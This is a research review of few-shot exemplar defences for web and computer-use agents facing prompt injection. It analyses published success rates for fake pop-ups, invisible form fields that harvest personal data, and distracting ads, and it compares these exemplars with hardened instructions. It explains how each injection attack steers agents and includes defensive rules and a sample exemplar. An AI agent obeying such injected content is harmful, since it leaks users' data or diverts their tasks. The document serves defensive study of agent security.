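# Few-shot examples as a defence for AI agents: how many are needed and what they transfer to

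## Agents, injected content and learning from examples

A few-shot defence for an AI agent is a small set of worked examples that a developer puts in the agent's prompt before it starts a task. Each example pairs a situation that contains an attack with a response that avoids it. The defence doesn't change the agent's underlying model. Researchers first used the idea with chat models, giving them examples of refusals so that they would decline harmful requests. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) applies it to agents that operate web pages and reports that fewer than three examples were enough against a given type of attack. How strong this evidence is depends on what counts as the same type of attack, how success is measured, and what the attacker knows.

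### How a screen-operating agent works

An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions on a user's behalf. Agents that operate a screen usually use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

An agent works in a loop. For example, one task in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is to find the lowest price for a 55-inch television on Walmart's website. The program around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and a record of earlier actions. The model writes out some reasoning (the page has a search box, and the next step is to use it), then outputs an action, such as a click or some text to type. The browser carries out the action, and the program takes a screenshot of the changed page for the next round. The loop continues until the model gives a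 final answer or reaches a limit, such as the ten steps Yang and colleagues allowed one of their agents.

Agents differ in what they receive at each round, called the observation. Zhang and colleagues use the term "computer-use agent" for one that gets only the screenshot and must give the screen coordinates of its next click. A browser-use agent also gets a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and input fields, drawn from the HTML (the code that describes the page), and picks its target by number. Some agents are hybrids. The VisualWebArena agent, which Yang and colleagues used for part of their work, receives a screenshot with numbered labels drawn over the clickable elements. SeeAct, which they also used, gets a plain screenshot first and then a lettered list of HTML elements.

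### Prompt injection, its two channels, and jailbreaks

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes the inputs an agent can normally trust (the developer's instructions and the user's request) from the observations it receives from the outside world, which it cannot trust. A conventional program would keep these apart, but a language model processes them as a single sequence. Separators mark where each part begins and ends, but nothing enforces the boundary. Text on a web page can therefore influence the model as if the user had written it.

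Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker tries to divert the agent from the user's task by placing instructions or misleading content in material the agent reads. Some authors call this "indirect prompt injection" or "agent hijacking".

A web page can carry an attack to the agent through two channels. The visual channel is the rendered screenshot, which can show a fake pop-up window. The textual channel is the page's HTML or other text, which can contain things that never appear on the screen, such as an invisible form field that collects private data. The two channels can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues built pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, while the button's harmful destination appeared only in the HTML. A defence that inspects only the screenshot has no access to that destination.

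Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although the two share some techniques. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to people using it to mean jailbreaking. On his definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection needs an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, distinguishes the two by the user's conduct, because in an indirect injection the user has done nothing wrong.

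The difference between jailbreaks and injections matters for a defence that uses examples. A chat model can respond correctly to a jailbreak by refusing. An agent facing an injection usually has a legitimate task to finish, so it has to ignore the injected text and keep using the rest of the page. Success against one problem is also weak evidence of success against the other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of attacks in the user's own messages worked, compared with an average of 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar sources.

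### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). If a prompt contains "7 May 2019 becomes 2019-05-07" and "12 June 2020 becomes 2020-06-12", then ends with "1 August 2021 becomes", the model will very likely continue with 2021-08-01, even though the rule is not in the prompt. The change ends when the examples are removed from the prompt.

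An exemplar is a worked pair of input and response. Yang and colleagues describe the effect of exemplars in terms of probability. Without them, an agent given an input Q produces an action A with probability Pr(A | Q). With a set of exemplars H in the prompt, the probability becomes Pr(A | Q, H). The attacker chooses a malicious Q that makes the right action less likely or a particular wrong action more likely. The defender controls H but not Q, and looks for a set of exemplars that makes the right action more likely when Q is malicious.

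H contains defensive exemplars, in which the input includes an attack and the response identifies and avoids it, and benign exemplars, in which there is no attack and the response carries out the task. Without benign exemplars, the agent might learn to see an attack in every page, because every page in its prompt contained one. In the defensive exemplars that Yang and colleagues wrote, the response lists the elements to ignore before it plans any action. They call their method in-context defense, but researchers also use that name for refusal exemplars in chat models, so "risk-analysis exemplars" is a less ambiguous name for the agent version.

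Few-shot examples appeal to developers mostly for practical reasons. Many agents are wrappers around a commercial model such as GPT-4o, which the developer may have no means of retraining. The developer does control the prompt, and anyone who can edit it can add three examples in an afternoon. If a new attack appears, the developer can write a new example. A written warning would take even less work, but earlier studies found that telling agents to ignore pop-ups or injected instructions gave little or no protection.

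Exemplars with screenshots make the prompt longer and the first call to the model more expensive, though a provider's caching can reduce the price of later calls. A more serious objection is that exemplars only add material to the same context as the attack. They make the right action more likely but cannot block a wrong one. A guard model, which is a separate model that checks the agent's inputs or actions, can block an action before the browser executes it.

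### What the success rates measure

In these experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its goal. The task success rate (SR) is the share in which the agent does what the study counts as correct.

A low attack success rate (ASR) does not guarantee a high task success rate (SR). In the main pop-up experiment of Yang and colleagues, risk-analysis exemplars reduced the ASR to 0.051, so the agent avoided the pop-up in about 95% of trials. Its SR was 0.403, which means that in more than half of the trials it neither fell for the attack nor finished the task. Most of these failures were unrelated to the defence, because the tasks are hard and the same agent also scored 0.403 with no attack and no exemplars.

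A relative reduction in ASR is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Against pop-ups, exemplars lowered the ASR from 0.583 to 0.051, which is a fall of 53 percentage points and a relative reduction of 91% (0.532 / 0.583). The first figure is the share of all trials that the defence rescued, and the second is the share of previously successful attacks that it removed. The two measures can rank results in opposite orders. Against one set of distracting advertisements, the same method lowered the ASR from 0.174 to zero, which is a larger relative reduction (100%) but a smaller fall (17 points).

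Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Some count a click on the pop-up, while others require the agent to complete the harmful action. Zhang and colleagues record three stages separately: whether the agent lands on the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the attacker's objective, for example by typing something into a false sign-in form. The scoring of SR varies too. Yang and colleagues scored whole tasks for pop-ups but single steps for hidden form fields, where a step counted as correct if the agent declined to choose any element.

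An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent on a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker got through within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about two dozen would have been enough to reach 99%. Some scenarios must therefore have been far more resistant than others, which the average for single attempts does not show.

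The best public evidence on how vulnerable leading agents were comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the British and American government AI institutes and several of the large laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks, making 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, eight of which involved operating a screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. 8,648 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate in the screen-operating scenarios was 16.2%. These rates are low partly because they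 count every failed attempt. Of the 37 scenarios in the final results, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. However, participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off external filters, so Dziemian, Lin and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

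Newer models resist prompt injection better, some of them by a lot. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Yang and colleagues' starting rate of 0.583 comes from older models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. A 91% reduction from that rate can't be used to predict how much exemplars would help a model that already resists most attacks.

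### Five things "generalises" can mean

Authors often write that a defence generalises. If the examples show an agent ignoring one design of pop-up on a shopping site, that claim could mean any of the following.

- A new instance of the same attack: the same design of pop-up appears on another page, during another task.
- A new variant: the attack is still a pop-up, but its appearance, wording or pretext has changed.
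- A new category: the attack works by another mechanism, such as a hidden form field.
- A new channel: the exemplars showed the attack in the screenshot, and now it arrives through the HTML, or the other way round.
- An adaptive attacker: someone who knows the defence, possibly down to the exemplars themselves, adjusts the attack until it works.

The 91% figure comes from an in-distribution test, in which the exemplars matched the test pop-ups in style and type of deception, so it concerns new instances. Yang and colleagues also ran an out-of-distribution test, in which the exemplars differed from the test attacks in style or type of deception. All the attacks still appeared on the agent's screen, so this test is mainly evidence about new variants.

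Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes how a large collection of attacks from a red team (people or programs that attack a system to test it) can turn out to be the same attack repeated thousands of times. The research behind the article found that retraining agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, so it isn't direct evidence about few-shot examples. But anyone who assembles a test set can make the same mistake of counting repeats of one attack as different attacks.

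Category and channel are also hard to separate in practice. Going from a visible pop-up to a hidden form field changes both, so if the agent fails, the result alone does not show whether the new category or the new channel caused the failure. A cleaner test would change one and hold the other fixed.

An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the defence. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts, in-context examples and decision rules, but not any model's weights, and can revise a page over up to ten rounds of feedback. A fixed set of attacks tests the exemplars against people who wrote without knowing about them, but an adaptive attacker can read the exemplars and look for whatever they leave out.

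## Pop-up windows: one, two or three examples

### The pop-up attack

Yang and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on pop-up windows. They used the attack from *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), in which Zhang, Yu and Yang drew fake windows onto the screenshots that agents received and counted how often the agents clicked on them. An experienced user would usually recognise and ignore these windows.

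Each window had up to four parts. A heading restated the user's task in a few words, an instruction specified where the agent should click, and a banner made the window look like a button. For agents that also read a text description of each element on the screen, the attack added a matching description of the window.

Zhang, Yu and Yang tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, which covers desktop software, and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, which covers websites. The agents clicked on the pop-up in 92.7% of steps on OSWorld and 73.1% on VisualWebArena. The paper's headline figure of 86% is the average over three set-ups, two of them on OSWorld. The lowest rate for any model was 62.1%, for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena.

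Whether agents clicked depended mostly on the text in the window. When the researchers left the window blank, GPT-4o never clicked on it in VisualWebArena. When they replaced the user's real task in the heading with a guess based on what was on the screen, GPT-4o's click rate fell from 62.1% to 8.0%, and with a fake virus warning it fell to 1.1%. The high rates on websites therefore depended on the attacker knowing the user's task, which a real attacker often wouldn't. This knowledge mattered less on OSWorld, where an agent that saw only screenshots still clicked in 53.9% of steps when the task was guessed.

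*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) also questions the realism of earlier tests, which used fixed templates for their pop-ups and often gave the agent no way to dismiss them. In the paper's own test, the pop-up has two buttons that both close it, and the attack succeeds only if the agent clicks the one that accepts the misleading content.

In this attack, the ASR is the share of steps in which the agent clicks on the pop-up window. The window appears at every step where the screen has room for it. If the agent clicks on it, the program discards the action and the agent carries on. Zhang, Yu and Yang also counted the share of tasks in which the agent clicked at least once. When the step rate was below 20%, the task rate was usually several times higher. In one test, the agent clicked in 10.4% of steps but in 44% of tasks. Outside a test, a single click can install malware or open a fraudulent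 site, so the task rate is closer to the user's risk.

### Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups

The simplest defence is to tell the agent not to click. Zhang, Yu and Yang ended the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with an instruction in capital letters to ignore pop-ups. It made almost no difference. GPT-4o's rate on VisualWebArena fell from 62.1% to 60.3%. On OSWorld, GPT-4-Turbo's rate rose slightly, from 93.3% to 95.9% with plain screenshots and from 91.8% to 93.4% with labelled ones.

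The researchers suspected that the agents could not tell pop-ups from the rest of the screen, in which case an instruction to ignore pop-ups would not help. The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this suspicion. In a sample of 50 successful attacks on each of the two kinds of OSWorld agent, the agents mentioned the click target supplied by the pop-up in about nine in ten of their explanations, as if it were an ordinary part of the page.

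A more specific instruction, which also told the agent to ignore requests to click, did somewhat better. It lowered the rates on OSWorld to 52.0% and 72.3%, but left the rate on VisualWebArena at 60.2%. It could also make an agent ignore instructions on a page that the agent needs to follow.

Repeating the warning helped much more than changing its wording. When the researchers put it in the agent's instructions at every step, the rate for the screenshot agent on OSWorld fell from 93.3% to below 10.4%, then rose to 10.4% when they reworded the pop-up to get around the warning. Even before that rewording, the agent clicked at least once in 32% of tasks, and the repeated warning hardly increased the number of tasks it completed. Still, the common summary that written warnings fail against pop-ups is too broad, since the warning that failed was given only once, at the start. In 2026, a different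 group, Zhang and colleagues, found that the instruction to ignore pop-ups still gave a newer open model no protection.

### How to build a risk-analysis exemplar

Yang and colleagues give each exemplar for the VisualWebArena agent a labelled screenshot and a user's task as its input. The response has three parts, always in the same order:

1. a defensive analysis, under the title "Risk/Distraction Analysis", which lists the elements to ignore;
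2. the reasoning that plans the next action, using only the elements that remain;
3. the action itself.

The following exemplar is an illustration built to that plan, not one from the paper.

- Screenshot: a page of second-hand bicycles on a classified-advertisements site. A window covers part of the list. Its heading repeats the user's task, and its only button has the label 14.
- Task: open the listing for the cheapest blue bicycle.
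- Risk/Distraction Analysis: Element 14 belongs to a window that is not part of the list of bicycles. The window refers to the task, but the task does not require it, because the page has its own search and sorting controls. Ignore element 14.
- Action planning: The list is not in order of price. Element 6 opens the sorting menu, so the next step is to click on it.
- Action: click element 6.

In a benign exemplar, the analysis is "Nothing atypical identified", and the planning and action follow as usual. For the pop-up tests, Yang and colleagues wrote three defensive and three benign exemplars by editing existing example pairs for the VisualWebArena agent. That agent learns its output format from examples, so it cannot run without any.

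The developer places the examples in the agent's conversation history, before the real task, as if the model had already dealt with those screens. They show the model what an attack looks like and what form its response should take. When the real screenshot arrives, the model tends to follow that form and write a risk analysis first.

The analysis comes first because a language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the model plans first, it chooses its action A with probability Pr(A | Q, H), given the input Q and the exemplars H, and any analysis comes after the choice. If it writes an analysis R first, the work splits into two easier stages. The model produces R with probability Pr(R | Q, H), then chooses an action with probability Pr(A | R, Q, H). When it makes that choice, the preceding text already includes a statement that the pop-up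 should be ignored.

Yang and colleagues show a failure from the reverse order, in which the agent plans its action before the analysis. The agent planned to click on the pop-up, then called the window atypical in its analysis but justified the click as fitting the task.

### Results on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5

All three models date from 2024. The table shows the results Yang and colleagues report for GPT-4o under attack. The last column converts each SR into a number of tasks, assuming the full set of 72 that Zhang, Yu and Yang used.

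| Condition | ASR | SR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.583 | 0.417 | 30 |
| Instruction to ignore pop-ups | 0.538 | 0.417 | 30 |
| Risk analysis requested, benign exemplars only | 0.553 | 0.415 | unclear |
| Main experiment | 0.051 | 0.403 | 29 |
| One defensive exemplar | 0.022 | 0.431 | 31 |
| Two defensive exemplars | 0.047 | 0.431 | 31 |
| Three defensive exemplars | 0.003 | 0.458 | 33 |
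| Three, with a different appearance or deception | 0.064 | 0.431 | 31 |
| Three, analysis before planning | 0.003 | 0.444 | 32 |
| Three, planning before analysis | 0.057 | 0.492 | unclear |

Most of the SR values are multiples of 1/72, which supports the assumption that there were 72 tasks. The exceptions, 0.415 and 0.492, are both possible with 65 tasks, so those two runs may have been incomplete.

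The other two models gave similar results. Exemplars lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's ASR from 0.616 to 0.052 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.614 to 0.071. These are relative reductions of 91.5% and 88.5%, so the paper's claim that the method removed over 90% of attacks on every model slightly overstates the reduction for Claude. Similar results on models from three companies are good evidence that the effect was not specific to GPT-4o. However, the three models were of the same generation, and all started with an ASR close to 0.6.

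### Whether fewer than three are enough

Yang and colleagues conclude that fewer than three exemplars are enough against a given type of attack. The best evidence is the drop in ASR from 0.553 with no defensive exemplars to 0.022 with one, for a pop-up that resembles the one in the exemplar. The prompt without defensive exemplars still included the benign ones and a request for a risk analysis. The drop is too large to be plausibly explained by noise.

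The differences between one, two and three exemplars are much less informative. The ASR was 0.022 with one, 0.047 with two and 0.003 with three, whereas it should have fallen each time if every exemplar taught the agent something more. Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in the experiments, and a rough count suggests they are right. Their agent had at most ten steps for each of 72 tasks, so the pop-up could appear no more than 720 times. At that maximum, the three rates correspond to about 16, 34 and 2 clicks. The clicks are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the tasks. If a click has no effect and the pop-up returns at the next step, as in the original attack, an agent that misreads one page may click the pop-up ten times in a row. Two such tasks would account for the whole difference between one exemplar and two.

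The paper gives some indication of how much its results vary between runs. In three experiments, the agent apparently had the same three defensive exemplars, the same three benign ones and the same order of reasoning, but the ASR was 0.051 in the main experiment and 0.003 in the other two. This gap is larger than the gap between one exemplar and two. Yang and colleagues do not explain it, but the agent in the main experiment may also have had the six exemplars written for other attacks, since the paper describes a single "unified" set of nine.

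The same gap weakens the finding about order. According to the paper, writing the analysis before the plan lowers the ASR by an order of magnitude, from 0.057 to 0.003. But the main experiment also put the analysis first and had an ASR of 0.051, almost the same as with the plan first. It is reasonable to expect the order to matter, and the example of the agent justifying its own click is persuasive, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

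The agent completed 31 of 72 tasks with one exemplar, 31 with two and 33 with three. Yang and colleagues also write that the success rate "improves steadily" with the number of exemplars, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show a trend, particularly when two runs with three exemplars and the same order of reasoning gave 33 and 32.

Two features of the experiment limit the claim that one defensive exemplar is enough. Every condition included the three benign exemplars, so an agent with one defensive exemplar had four worked examples in its prompt, all in the risk-analysis format. Nobody has shown that a single exemplar on its own would do as well. The comparison of different numbers of exemplars also used only in-distribution ones.

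For the out-of-distribution test, Yang and colleagues kept the attack unchanged and wrote three new defensive exemplars that did not match it. The ASR was 0.064, 89% below the undefended rate. This is one of the paper's more encouraging results, because a developer can't know in advance what an attacker's pop-up will look like. However, the test used three exemplars, so it is not evidence that one would be enough. An agent might recognise a near copy from a single example but need several different ones to learn what fake windows have in common, and the experiments do not test this.

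The ASR counts steps rather than tasks, so even the low figures leave some risk, and an ASR of 0.051 does not mean that 95% of tasks were free of clicks. If the agent clicked with a probability of 0.051 at each of ten steps, independently, it would click at least once in about 41% of tasks (1 − 0.949^10 ≈ 0.41). At 0.003 per step, the figure would be about 3%, a large difference for a user whose agent runs many steps a day. The real share of tasks with a click in the main experiment was probably well below 41%, since clicks tend to cluster and many tasks end before the tenth step.

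### Why task success barely changes

Examples removed nine-tenths of the clicks on pop-ups, but in the main experiment GPT-4o finished 30 tasks without examples and 29 with them. It might have been expected to finish more with them, since it stopped wasting more than half of its steps.

The pop-ups had not reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o finished, so the exemplars had no lost performance to restore. With no attack and no defence, it finished 29 of the 72 tasks, compared with 30 under attack. In this set-up, a click on the pop-up wastes one step and changes nothing on the page. Many VisualWebArena tasks also begin close to their goal, and Zhang, Yu and Yang found that agents could finish more than half of them within five steps. An agent with ten steps can therefore waste several and still finish an easy task, and the extra steps don't help with a task beyond its ability.

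The attack did more damage in the original experiment, where GPT-4o completed 46 of the same 72 tasks (63.9%) without pop-ups and 33 (45.8%) with them. That agent had 30 steps and used an earlier version of GPT-4o. On OSWorld, where tasks take longer, pop-ups cut the completion rate of GPT-4-Turbo with labelled screenshots from 52% to 8%. Testing exemplars on those tasks would have left far more room for improvement.

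Gemini and Claude completed slightly fewer tasks under attack, and exemplars appear to have reversed the loss. Gemini completed 28 tasks without an attack, 25 with pop-ups, and 29 with pop-ups and exemplars. Claude completed 29, 26 and 30. The pattern is the same for both, but each change is only three or four tasks.

SR is no better at detecting whether the exemplars harm ordinary performance. When there was no attack, adding exemplars raised GPT-4o's count from 29 to 33, left Gemini's at 28 and raised Claude's from 29 to 31. Yang and colleagues suggest that the exemplars may help the agent to plan, by giving it more patterns to follow. These numbers rule out a large loss of ability on ordinary pages, but not a small one. They also don't cover the case in which over-suspicion is most likely, because the attack-free condition added no legitimate windows to the ordinary tasks. Real websites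 open windows that the user needs, such as a choice of delivery date or a request to confirm a purchase. An agent that had learned to ignore every window would score well on the pop-up test but fail on those sites.

### Separating the examples from the analysis

A risk-analysis example shows the agent an attack and also makes it write an analysis before acting. If the analysis alone protected the agent, a developer could leave out the screenshots and ask for the analysis in a sentence.

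In an appendix, Yang and colleagues kept the request for a risk analysis but removed the defensive exemplars. The attack success rate against GPT-4o was 0.553, compared with 0.583 with no defence and 0.051 in the main experiment, which included the exemplars. The request alone was therefore not enough against pop-ups, although it was enough to stop distracting advertisements.

This control is imperfect because the three benign exemplars stayed in the prompt to show the agent its output format. Each included an analysis with the verdict that nothing was atypical, and the agent may have repeated that verdict when it met a real pop-up. The exemplars could therefore have made the request less effective, in which case 0.553 understates the effect of a request alone. A better control would have used format examples without any analysis.

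The experiments lack the opposite control, in which the defensive exemplars would leave out the written analysis and show only a screenshot with a pop-up, a plan and a correct action. Without this control, the experiments can't show how much the analysis adds to the examples.

In the test of reasoning order, the attack success rate (ASR) still fell from 0.583 to 0.057 when the agent planned before it analysed, even though the analysis came too late to guide the plan. This is indirect evidence that most of the benefit comes from having seen the attack and a correct response to it. It is not conclusive, because the model could still read the analysis in each exemplar before it wrote its plan.

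Written reasoning is also not always enough to prevent an attack. Zhang, Yu and Yang found successful attacks in which the agent's reasoning never mentioned the pop-up. In one, the agent correctly explained that it should click on the departure city field, but then gave coordinates influenced by the pop-up. A risk analysis can likewise be correct without controlling the action that follows.

If the examples work without the analysis, developers could drop it and save the time and money needed to generate it at every step. But they would lose a record of what the agent ignored, which a person can check when something goes wrong.

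### Hardened instructions in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) gives a reason to doubt that examples are the only prompt-based method that works, despite the weak results for written warnings. This benchmark tested prompt injection against agents that operate a computer through text commands. The agents worked on 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and met malicious instructions in files, file names and command output. Across 19 models without any defence, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded.

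The comparison of defences was smaller, with five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, which the researchers chose because agents were especially vulnerable on them. The undefended ASR on this subset averaged 58.2%. Hardened instructions were the most effective of the five defences, lowering the average to 14.3%. Marking off untrusted text with labels lowered it to about 26%, and paraphrasing that text before the agent read it lowered it to about 42%. The two guard models left it at about 44%.

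The hardened instructions put the user's task in brackets and tell the model to follow only what is inside them. They differ from "ignore pop-ups" in two ways. They specify what the agent should obey and class everything else as information, so the agent doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of attack. They also add a short reminder after every observation, which puts the rule next to each new piece of untrusted text. Zhang, Yu and Yang had already seen a large improvement from repeating a warning at each step, so repetition may explain much of the success. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the two features separately.

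The effect of hardened instructions on useful work varied by model. The share of tasks completed under attack, as rated by an automated judge, rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Some of these changes may reflect gaps in the data, because the researchers ran the hardened instructions on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models.

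These results do not show that instructions are better than exemplars. INFUSE did not test an exemplar defence, its agents worked with text rather than screenshots, and its five models were all small or inexpensive. Its attacks, like the pop-ups, were fixed in advance. INFUSE counts tasks in which the agent gave in at any point, while the pop-up ASR counts single steps, so a fall from 58.2% to 14.3% of tasks could represent at least as much protection as a fall from 0.583 to 0.051 of steps.

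Yang and colleagues compared their exemplars with an instruction to ignore pop-ups, which left the ASR at 0.538. INFUSE suggests a baseline that would be much harder to beat, which is a general rule about whose instructions to follow, repeated after every screenshot. The rule needs no example of the attack, so a developer could write it before anyone had seen the pop-up it was meant to stop.

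## Hidden form fields and advertisements: do examples cross from images to text?

A few examples protect an agent well against pop-ups similar to those shown. The method would be much more useful if it also worked against attacks that no example shows, including attacks that never appear on the screen. Yang and colleagues tested risk-analysis exemplars against two other attacks, a hidden form field and a set of distracting advertisements, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply for both. But in each test the agent had seen examples of the attack it faced, so the results do not show that learning from images carries over to text.

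### How the hidden field works

Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) introduced the hidden field in *EIA* ("environmental injection attack"). The attacker controls a website, or a software component that its developers use, and adds an extra input field to a page where people enter personal details. The field is transparent, so the page looks almost the same. A short label in the HTML presents the field as the right place for the information. If the agent types the user's name or card number there, the attacker receives it and the agent carries on with its task.

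The attack exploits SeeAct's two-stage process. In the first stage, the agent looks at a screenshot and describes its next action in words, such as typing the first name into the first-name box. The hidden field is not visible in the screenshot, so it does not affect this description. In the second stage, the agent picks the element that fits the description from a list of HTML elements. The list includes the hidden field, so two elements now fit, and the agent may pick the false one.

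Liao and colleagues tested the attack on 177 steps from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites. Some of the false fields were new forms and others were copies of the real field. The attack worked in up to 70% of steps when the agent ran on GPT-4V. A standard malware scanner flagged none of the altered pages, and three different warnings in the system prompt made almost no difference. Liao and colleagues suggest that the label reads like ordinary guidance, and that the model has no clear idea of what a normal website contains. The second explanation is a reason to try examples, which could show the model what a normal website contains.

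Their experiments also show that an attack can need the visual channel as well as the textual one. In one version, the attacker wanted the user's whole request rather than a single detail. The invisible field never captured it, because the agent's first stage had already selected a name as the next thing to type, based on a screenshot that didn't show the injected text. When the researchers made that text faintly visible, the attack succeeded in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V.

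### Results against hidden fields

Yang and colleagues tested three forms of the attack on a SeeAct agent running GPT-4o. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each, with the number of steps in brackets.

| Form of the attack | No defence | Instruction | Exemplars | 95% interval with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New form, label in its text | 0.415 (71) | 0.433 (74) | 0.117 (20) | 0.08 to 0.17 |
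| New form, label in an attribute | 0.427 (73) | 0.456 (78) | 0.170 (29) | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Copy of the real field | 0.427 (73) | 0.526 (90) | 0.035 (6) | 0.02 to 0.07 |

The step counts assume a total of 171, the only total from 170 to 177 that fits the published rates. Yang and colleagues removed two web pages from the original 177 steps to build their exemplars. The intervals treat the steps as independent, but many come from the same tasks and websites, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

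Even so, the exemplars clearly help. Without a defence, the intervals run from about 0.34 to 0.50, well above all three intervals with exemplars. The relative reductions are 72%, 60% and 92%.

The exemplars worked best against the copied field, which is surprising, because a copy should be the hardest to tell from the original. Perhaps an agent that is looking for oddities notices two nearly identical entries in a list. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

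Compared with no defence, the written instruction raised the ASR by 4%, 7% and 23% in relative terms, or by 3, 5 and 17 steps. The two smaller increases could easily be noise. If the two runs were independent samples, chance would produce a gap of 17 steps or more, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that the instruction didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

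### When choosing neither field counts as success

With exemplars, the task success rate (SR) seems to recover almost completely, but the agent may have done nothing in many of the recovered steps. With no attack, the agent got 150 of the 171 steps right. A copied field cut this to 79, and exemplars raised it to 140.

SeeAct's list of HTML elements does not show where each element appears on the page. When the list contains a real and a false first-name field, nothing in it proves which is real. The false field has an odd label, but Yang and colleagues point out that careless web design could also produce one. They concluded that the agent should reject both fields, so they counted the agent as successful on an attacked step if it answered that none of the elements matched.

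This rule makes sense for security, because an agent can't leak data through a form it leaves empty. But it is a poor measure of usefulness, because an empty form also stops the user's order or booking. Someone who only wanted to keep agents from using a website could do so by adding one hidden field.

Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the successes were abstentions. Exemplars added 61 successes against the copied field, and all 61 could have been abstentions. The number of abstentions could exceed 61 if the agent also began to reject both fields in steps it used to get right. The same doubt applies to the 44 and 33 successes that exemplars added against the two kinds of new form.

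On pages with no attack, exemplars lowered the number of correct steps only from 150 to 145. An abstention there presumably counted as a failure, so the agent did not abstain everywhere. A harder test would be a page with no attack but two similar fields, such as billing name and delivery name. It would also help to count separately how often the agent under attack chose the real field, the false field or neither.

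### Distracting advertisements

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, studied non-malicious pages that distract an agent. In the part that Yang and colleagues used, a box containing an advertisement, a notification or an alert covered the homepage of a simulated web shop. The box had one of three layouts, with 208, 220 and 234 screenshots respectively. The agent was supposed to dismiss the box, and it failed if it followed the box's suggestion.

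Examples lowered the attack success rate from 0.245, 0.266 and 0.174 in the three layouts to zero in all of them. An instruction lowered it to 0.146, 0.135 and 0.064. If Yang and colleagues used all the screenshots, there were no successes in a little over 200 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears because the right action was the same in every screenshot. An agent that had only learned to dismiss whatever was in front of it would also have scored perfectly. Because every page in the dataset contained a distraction, Yang and colleagues wrote no benign exemplars for this agent and could not check how it behaved on ordinary pages. The exemplars may not have been necessary, since asking for a risk analysis without exemplars also stopped the advertisements.

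The test also involved text, because Yang and colleagues used a version of the agent that receives the available actions as a text list alongside the screenshot. In Ma and colleagues' own experiments, pop-up boxes distracted GPT-4o in 6.5% of cases when it had only the screenshot and in 26.0% when it also had the list. Part of the increase could come from a fall in invalid answers, from 6.8% to 0.9%. But even if every invalid answer with the screenshot alone had been a distraction, the rate would have been only 13.4%, so putting the options into words seems to have made the distraction stronger.

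The pop-up windows also came with a text description, so none of the three attacks reached the agent as an image alone. "From images to text" therefore only roughly describes the step from pop-ups to hidden fields.

### Covering an attack and transferring to it

Yang and colleagues emphasise that a single set of nine defensive exemplars handled three kinds of attack, but the set contained three exemplars for each kind. The result therefore shows that the agent resists attacks its examples include (coverage), not that it also resists attacks they leave out (transfer). Without transfer, a developer has to wait until someone discovers a new attack before writing examples of it.

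To test transfer, researchers would give the agent exemplars of one attack and measure the ASR of another. The table lists the possible combinations, with the ASRs that Yang and colleagues measured with GPT-4o when the exemplars matched the attack.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Tested on pop-ups | Tested on hidden fields | Tested on advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 0.415 to 0.427 | 0.174 to 0.266 |
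| Pop-ups only | 0.003 to 0.047 | not tested | not tested |
| Hidden fields only | not tested | 0.035 to 0.170 | not tested |
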